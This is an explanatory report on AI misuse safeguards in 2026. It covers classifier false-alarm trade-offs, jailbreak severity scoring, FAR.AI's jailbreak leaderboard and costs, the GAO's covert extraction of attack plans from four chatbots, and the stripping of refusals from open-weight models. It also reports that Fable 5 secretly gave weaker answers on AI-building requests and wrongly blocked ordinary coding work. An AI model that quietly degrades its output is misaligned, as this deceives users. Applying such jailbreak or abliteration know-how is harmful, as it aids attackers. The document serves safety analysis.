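The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only the probably harmless requests just inside the boundary, and Anthropic says this happened to Amazon's researchers. An attacker would need a much stronger jailbreak to reach the dangerous requests. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, and the independent tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found none in July.

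This protection makes Fable 5 less useful to legitimate users. Rerouting limits the harm from each mistake, because a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. But a security worker who bought Fable 5 for its skill at finding flaws gets the weaker model for that work. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

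Complaints began on launch day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". A separate safeguard caused more anger. When Fable 5 detected requests about building advanced AI models, it deliberately gave weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic, and within about a day it apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Users who suspect a safeguard exists to hold back competitors have less reason to tolerate its mistakes.

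Anthropic said it left such a wide margin because it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". With more time, it might have trained a classifier that blocked fewer harmless requests and missed fewer harmful ones. But the company had just filed confidentially to go public and faced strong rivals, so a delay would have hurt its business. Competition seems to have contributed to a launch with crude safeguards, though it did not lead Anthropic to launch with loose ones.

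### The false-alarm calculation

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a developer receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

dangerous requests stopped = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests stopped = 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

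Only about one in every thousand blocked requests is dangerous. The developer could not easily find the dangerous ones by hand, since a reviewer spending one minute on each blocked request would need almost 1,700 hours.

The developer can change the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. The next table adds two more invented settings, one looser and one stricter.

| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
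|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 on average | about 500,000 |

Moving from loose to middle stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks 90,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra dangerous request stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only 0.9 more dangerous requests on average and blocks another 400,000 harmless ones, or about 444,000 for each. Blocking that many harmless requests might still be justified if one missed request could help someone shut down a hospital's network, but clearly not if the request concerned a minor flaw that Kimi K2.7 could find.

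These figures leave out repeated attempts, so the real miss rate is higher for people who keep trying. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is also narrower than the 99% in the example, because it covers only one reported technique, not dangerous requests in general.

Filtering works much better when the developer knows more about who is asking. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were dangerous, the same middle setting would stop 9,900 of them and block about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one in eleven blocked requests would be dangerous. A developer that can identify suspicious accounts, as OpenAI tries to do with Astra, can therefore apply strict settings to them and disrupt other users much less.

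Now suppose a rival sells an equally good model at the loose setting. For the same traffic, its customers run into 10,000 mistaken blocks, compared with 100,000 for the careful developer's customers. The blocks mostly affect programmers, security workers and biologists, who may hit several in a day and have good reason to switch. They notice each refusal but not the attacks that a strict setting prevents. The harm from the nine extra dangerous answers falls mostly on people other than the rival and its customers.

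People who want to misuse a model have the same reason to switch. If all 100 dangerous requests move to the rival, 10 get through there, and the careful developer's strict setting protects nobody but still annoys its remaining customers. A common minimum setting would remove the rival's advantage only if it covered every developer with a comparable model, and the June order covered just one developer.

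### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. Software security has had one for years in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws by severity. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It uses four criteria:

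- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same jailbreak works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

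The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It also has four factors, which Kumari's *Explained* lists as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure severity and the other two likelihood. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* reports that the capability gain score limits how far the others can move the rating in either direction, and finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

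Neither body appears to have published a score for Amazon's finding, but the public evidence allows a rough one on the Forum's scale.

Capability gain scores 0 if Anthropic's comparison is right, because eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration and several could find the same flaws. Scope probably scores 1. The technique worked on several flaws, so it was not limited to a single target. But a 3 requires unrelated kinds of attack, and finding flaws and demonstrating one of them are closely related tasks. Ease of deployment might also score 1, because the requests took little skill but someone would still have had to build an attack from the answers.

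The bypass probably scores 2 for ease of discovery. The researchers found it within days of the launch by asking fairly ordinary questions, but it could not just be looked up. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the highest if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The draft handles this case badly because Amazon's finding arguably fits both descriptions.

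With no capability gain, the other three scores hardly matter, and the finding gets the lowest rating. A government that believed the bypass had unlocked dangerous abilities would score that gain at 2 or 3 and reach a very different result. In June, the framework would have shown both sides that they disagreed about one measurable thing, the capability gain, though it would not have settled the dispute. A neutral laboratory could have tested for that gain by giving the same tasks to other models.

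Both frameworks measure capability gain against whatever is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in 2021 in a widely used logging tool. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner can detect it. This approach makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it has the same weakness as marginal risk, because one developer's weak safeguards lower the score of similar jailbreaks at every other developer.

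## Outside tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (2026)

Most figures on how well safeguards work come from the developers that built them. In 2026 two outside bodies tested the four best-known American chatbots, and their results seem to conflict. In July FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, found no universal jailbreak for the newest Claude and ChatGPT models but hundreds each for Gemini and Grok. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reported that it had obtained usable attack plans from all four.

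### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the blocks that tend to work. The team tested each model on the same 1,500 attacks.

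The team tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and computer security. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests in a field. Attacks that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one field. Anthropic's 2025 bounty had a stricter standard, requiring answers to all ten of its questions.

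| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, since each model did worst in much the same fields under both methods.

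FAR.AI also tested two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak for either. The Opus 4.8 result is useful because Anthropic's system sends that model many of the requests it blocks on Fable 5.

Some requests worked without a jailbreak. The team repeated each plain request ten times, and Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 most technical ones. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one, and Fable 5 for none.

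### Biology held, even on the weak models

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and the expert found none in biology for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also measured the share of plain technical requests that each company's system blocked before the model began to answer, and this blocking likely explains the biology results.

| Field | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
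|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Chemical | 100% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 38.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 19.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Computer security | 100% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |

Google and Grok's developer blocked most biology requests with a separate system and left most of the other fields to the model's own refusals. Random search broke both models in all four other fields. Early blocking can't fully explain why some models resisted attack, because most chemical and explosives requests reached GPT-5.6 Sol and testing still found no universal jailbreak. Its refusal training or the checks on its answers must have stopped those attacks.

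The biology result may also overstate how well the safeguards worked. FAR.AI used a language model to judge the answers, and when people checked 600 of its verdicts, they found it had missed about a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, an attack that truly worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count. Some attacks that fell just short may therefore have deserved to count, although ten expert-guided attacks did reach 75% in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3.

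### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are averages, meaning what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, though, and ten jailbreaks that are small variations on a single trick are really one discovery. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding the first:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

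A candidate is one combination of building blocks. The imagined attacker tries it on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Confirming that a survivor is universal takes 103 requests, including the first 8, so if a share s of candidates survives the first screen:

attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the quick screen, one in 50 candidates is universal, and near-duplicates raise the cost by half. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the first universal jailbreak costs 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. Without the screen, each candidate would take 103 attempts, and the cost would be about $155.

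With FAR.AI's real data, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. The exact dollar figures are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on the method. Computer security is Grok's cheapest field by the simple average, at $24, but its most expensive by the formula, at $206. The order of the models is more reliable, because it stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

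Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they count only the price of using the model. Someone without the toolkit would have to build one or hire somebody who could. The formula also leaves out the time and new accounts an attacker would need if their accounts kept getting banned. But someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum pays almost nothing.

### What zero in 1,000 can prove

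A model that resists 1,000 random attacks may still be open to others. If a share p of all possible attacks would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

FAR.AI's random search shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in its collection are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A collection of 100 million attacks could therefore contain anywhere from zero to about 300,000 that work. The expert's 500 failures make a high number less likely, but they reflect one person's idea of what tends to work.

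FAR.AI makes the same allowance in its cost estimate. For a model with no successes, it calculates as if about three candidates had succeeded, and concludes that a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would probably cost at least $14,200 to find. It gives this figure for every model and field where it found nothing, with or without the quick screen, even though the screen greatly changes all the other estimates. The figure is therefore better read as a rough sign that a model is much harder to break than Grok than as the price of breaking that particular model.

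All these numbers apply only to fixed attacks, which send a prepared message and perhaps a prepared follow-up. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. These methods can work especially well on the best-defended models. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK's AI Security Institute eventually broke every system it tested, so the zeros for Claude and ChatGPT are probably better evidence that a jailbreak takes effort than that none exists.

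FAR.AI also didn't measure whether the answers were correct or would have given anyone real uplift. Anthropic's earlier experiments suggested that jailbreaks can make a model much less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which that loss disappears as models improve. The team tested the models only in conversation, not as agents, so the results are weak evidence about the kind of hacking that GTG-1002 and Operation Snowball involved.

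### The attacker pays the lowest price

An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. For a given task:

attacker's price = the lowest jailbreak cost among all models capable of the task

If all four models could do some harmful task equally well, an attacker would pay $58 by FAR.AI's averages, the price of breaking Grok. That would not change if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If Grok became as hard to break as Fable 5, the attacker would move to Gemini and the price would rise to $278. It would pass $14,000 only once Gemini was just as hard to break. An open-weight model with the same ability and its refusals trained away would then bring the price down to almost nothing.

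A bad actor needs a model capable of the task, so strong safeguards on the best model still restrict access to what only that model can do, such as finding flaws in software that weaker models have already searched. This protection lasts until a less careful rival catches up. When several models can do a task, the developer with the weakest safeguards determines how hard it is for bad actors to get help.

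As in the false-alarm calculation for Fable 5, a careful developer therefore gains little from stricter safeguards when attackers can switch to another model. Only the company with the weakest safeguards could make misuse harder by acting alone, and it has shown the least interest in doing so.

Real attackers are less efficient than this. They may not know which model is weakest, and they may prefer a tool they already use, as the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs seem to have done. Each failed attempt also gives a provider a chance to notice them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker may give up, get caught or find a weak model. A strong safeguard can help stop an attacker who happens to try that model first. FAR.AI withheld the working jailbreaks and showed the companies an unredacted report before publication, but attackers can still use the public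 ranking to choose where to start.

The argument also complicates the rating of jailbreaks. On the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that produced only what Grok already provides would score zero for capability gain. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies.

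### A minimum for everyone

Because attackers can choose whichever model is cheapest to break, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all developers. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily found version of the attacks in its collection should reliably get dangerous help from a model in the five fields. A model that fails the standard is open to attacks that rivals already stop with publicly described methods, such as separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activations. FAR.AI doesn't claim that meeting the standard makes a model secure.

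FAR.AI concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is well supported for the attacks it tried, because Anthropic and OpenAI were selling products at the time that stopped them, and the cost of running Anthropic's classifiers had fallen to less than 1% of the cost of running the model.

But every request in the test was harmful, so a model that refused all chemistry questions would get a perfect score for chemistry. Fable 5 blocked 100% of plain requests in every field with the same system whose wide safety margin annoyed programmers and security workers in June. The leaderboard doesn't show how many harmless questions each company turned away, which a developer deciding whether to adopt the standard would want to know. A fair standard would need a second score for those refusals, because otherwise companies could climb the ranking just by moving the threshold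 on their classifiers.

The standard is also voluntary. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services, which would give a company at the bottom a commercial reason to improve.

### Grok at the weak end

xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, released Grok 4 in July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, the company admitted that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes. It described three protections. xAI had trained the model to refuse, put a refusal policy into the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and added filters that rejected requests about biological and chemical weapons, among other topics.

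xAI added the filters in response to a test of practical virology, on which Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% with its safeguards removed. Human experts average 22.1%. xAI decided that its refusal policy was enough for hacking, because models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. That decision was easier to defend in August 2025 than after the hacking campaigns and tests of the following year. The company rated the overall risk of malicious use as low.

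xAI's own tests supported that rating. It reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of thousands of harmful requests, even when the testers added jailbreaks. On a separate test of harmful tasks for agents, it complied 14% of the time without any jailbreak.

Eleven months later, FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5's safeguards were strong and weak roughly where that card would suggest. They held in biology, where xAI had put filters, but failed in computer security and nuclear weapons, where xAI had relied on refusals. Chemistry was the exception. xAI had announced filters there too, but the system blocked only 38.9% of plain chemical requests, and random search broke it. FAR.AI tested later models with different attacks, so its results don't show that xAI's 1% was false, but they do show that a low figure on a developer's own jailbreak test may mean little once somebody combines known tricks.

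Grok improved only in biology, where the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they produced about as many on the newer model, or more. The company, now called SpaceXAI, evidently could close a gap in the field it cared about most. FAR.AI announced that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every field tested, but the full report doesn't support that for biology.

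Responding publicly to the GAO's test, SpaceXAI said it had improved "every layer" of its technology since the spring, including the model's ability to refuse requests whose harmful purpose is hidden, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Grok 4.5 came last in FAR.AI's test in July, between the GAO's test and this reply, so some of the improvements may have been in place by then and others may have come later. By December SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.7, which may do better or worse than the model FAR.AI tested.

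### The GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026 its investigators used the four platforms without telling the companies. They chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that in less than 12 hours every platform produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

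All four platforms at first refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these measures with common techniques. The GAO then checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable, though they contained some factual errors. For safety, the investigators didn't test every instruction. The agency has not published its prompts or said which company's model produced which plan.

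Account monitoring did little to stop the test. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others deleted parts of the conversations, and the GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors.

According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), SpaceXAI told the GAO that it adjusts its moderation to the type of account, and that the paid American accounts the investigators used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. Sorting users by risk can work well, as the false-alarm calculation for Fable 5 showed, but only if a dangerous user can't easily join the trusted group. Someone planning an attack in the United States could get a paid American account without much difficulty.

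### How much the objections take away

Anthropic's main complaint was that the GAO had no comparison group. Without one, the tests can't show how much the chatbots added to what a person could find with an ordinary search engine. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful. It also says that the information "wasn't new", and that the platforms helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. But it told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, so the claim about weeks or months is an unmeasured judgement. A comparison matters because, in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, help that looked useful on paper made no clear difference to whether they completed the core tasks.

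This objection is strong against the claim that chatbots make attacks more likely, but much weaker against the claim that the safeguards failed, because the platforms answered requests they themselves treated as ones to refuse.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare platforms. The GAO tested each platform on only one of two scenarios, which may not be equally hard. Even if they are, investigators like these who succeeded in only 47% of such attempts would still get four out of four about 5% of the time. But one success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard, and the investigators succeeded on every platform.

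The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to make the plans. Outsiders can't tell how much the investigators contributed, because the prompts and most of the answers are secret. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. The GAO replied by pointing to its description of its methods and said ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. If the investigators already knew what a good plan needed, a real novice might have got less from the same conversations.

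All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. The GAO had used the consumer models of the time, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI supported its claim by giving GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's original responses. The newer model generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. It refused the requests behind the three original responses that OpenAI thought had broken its policies.

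Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the replay, and it is an easier test than the original. The investigators changed their approach whenever ChatGPT refused. In the replay, when Astra refuses an old request, the test moves on to the next one, whereas a real attacker would rephrase it. The replay is therefore decent evidence that Astra handles those requests better, but weak evidence that the same investigators would have failed against Astra.

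OpenAI's count of three bad responses out of 325 is a failure rate of about 0.9%, but an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals if the few answers that get through are the ones he needs. One company's representatives told the GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and most of the rest had been redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of the GAO told FedScoop that this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but that his team had still got what it was after.

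The GAO was sensible to withhold its prompts from the public, but the companies need them to fix the problem. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The GAO also didn't name the platforms, which spares the worst performer embarrassment, whereas FAR.AI's leaderboard names its lowest scorer.

### Why Claude and ChatGPT passed one test and not the other

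The two results are compatible because the GAO and FAR.AI tested different things. FAR.AI looked for one reusable attack that would work on at least 54 of 72 requests in a field. The GAO needed only one plan from each platform, by any method. A tester could assemble a plan piece by piece from a model that has no universal jailbreak.

Newer models explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored zero in FAR.AI's tests, and it may be among the "GPT-5 series" models that the GAO used. Claude Opus 4.8 also did well, and neither model had the extra safeguards that Anthropic built for Fable 5.

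The topic probably mattered more. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their strongest safeguards around biology and computer security. Planning an attack with conventional means involves many questions about places, dates and ordinary materials, and a classifier trained to recognise technical knowledge about weapons may not flag them. FAR.AI did test requests about explosives, but these were technical or openly harmful, and every model recognised them as dangerous. In the work Davies describes, breaking a model's safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

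The GAO's investigators could also spend hours learning from each refusal, while FAR.AI sent a prepared message and at most a few prepared follow-ups. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026) reports that researchers got past the biological safeguards of major chatbots through persistent conversation. In December the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of AI hazards that also found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. So safeguards may be weaker against a patient person than FAR.AI's July results suggest, even in the fields where they are strongest.

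## GLM-5.2 (2026): an open-weight model a few months behind

FAR.AI and the GAO tested models that run on their developers' own computers, so each developer could respond by strengthening safeguards for every user at once. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, gave up that option on 16 June 2026, when it published the weights of GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and Z.ai cannot monitor, update or withdraw it.

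SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them and performed only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

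### Scores and refusals

Opus 4.7's refusals left SaferAI's comparison in hacking incomplete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided most of this problem by testing the closed models with their classifiers switched off. These are some of the results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
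|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 was well behind at hacking and programming but about level on science questions. The gap could be smaller in biology than in hacking, or the science test could just have become too easy to separate the models.

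Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed and found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They tested how well it investigates attacks and finds flaws, whereas CAISI's first test measures the harder step of turning a flaw into a working exploit. Graphistry's researchers also suggested, without proving it, that Z.ai had illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If so, those closed models' answers helped train a free competitor.

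CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the second group, which would explain why its findings on refusals seem to contradict CAISI's. Bad actors can leave out their purpose, so the refusals in the first group offer little protection.

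GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### How many months behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has only a few such networks. Its internal tests of open-weight models released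 between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. In overall ability, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in 2026 on its index of general capabilities.

AISI warns that its figure covers only hacking. For biology, the closest thing to a measurement is SaferAI's vague "few months".

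Open-weight models are also cheap to use. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

This kind of lag measures how long ago closed models were as capable as open models are now. It does not predict when open models will reach today's frontier, and AISI said its results could not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai's next model provided early evidence on that question.

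### GLM-5.3, two months later

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

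In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's direct comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for V8 in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview in 6, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in none.

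Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. By these two tests, a capability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell became free to download in less than five months. Other open-weight developers were further behind. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on the same measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The lag of open-weight models therefore depends on whichever open-weight developer is ahead, and one release can shorten it for everyone.

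Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it has an interest in making a free rival look dangerous. But the comparison also shows a free model almost matching the one Anthropic had reserved for selected partners, which is awkward for a company that charges for access. CAISI's separate assessment also makes the result more credible.

### Why a download cannot be protected

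Classifiers, account monitoring and bans protect only hosted models. In July the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that people can add to a downloaded model. It is useful to a company that wants to offer a safe service, but someone who wants to misuse the model will not install it.

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain when someone downloads the model, but anyone who has the file can change the weights again. They can train the model further or use abliteration, an edit that removes a model's capacity to refuse.

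*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards. The published model refused plain harmful requests about as often as Claude models do. Simple techniques got past those refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. After Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3 (edited its weights to suppress refusals), the model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

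That last result is worse than some experts expected. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes abliteration of the largest models as uncertain and often damaging to them. If abliteration always made models much less capable, that damage would be a kind of safeguard, but GLM-5.3 suggests that developers cannot count on it.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from older open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and compared each model's dangerous abilities before and after. The difference grew with model size, so a refusal rate measured on the published version becomes a poorer guide to the risk as models grow.

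Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions without safeguards are already on Hugging Face, so many misusers would not need to remove the safeguards themselves. A site that hosts these versions is a distributor, and distributors' mistakes could contribute to a terrorist attack, according to the Belfer Center's analysis. The site could delete the versions it hosts, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 within hours in June.

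Hardware is still an obstacle for attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold, so an attacker would have to rent or buy a powerful server. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking and has only 320 billion parameters, so this obstacle is already shrinking.

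### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that publishes weights should therefore ask how dangerous the model could become after someone alters it. OpenAI tested this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. Wallace and colleagues described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

OpenAI's researchers assumed that an attacker would remove the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser to help. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in a programming environment. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight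 models of the time but did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it can only show how dangerous OpenAI's own researchers could make the model with 2025 methods. The weights will still be available when somebody finds better methods. The test also assesses marginal risk by comparing the model with other open-weight models, so it gets easier to pass each time someone publishes a stronger one.

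*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that testing for misuse matters especially for open-weight models, because they have almost no safeguards after release. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking benchmarks or safeguards.

### Removing the knowledge instead

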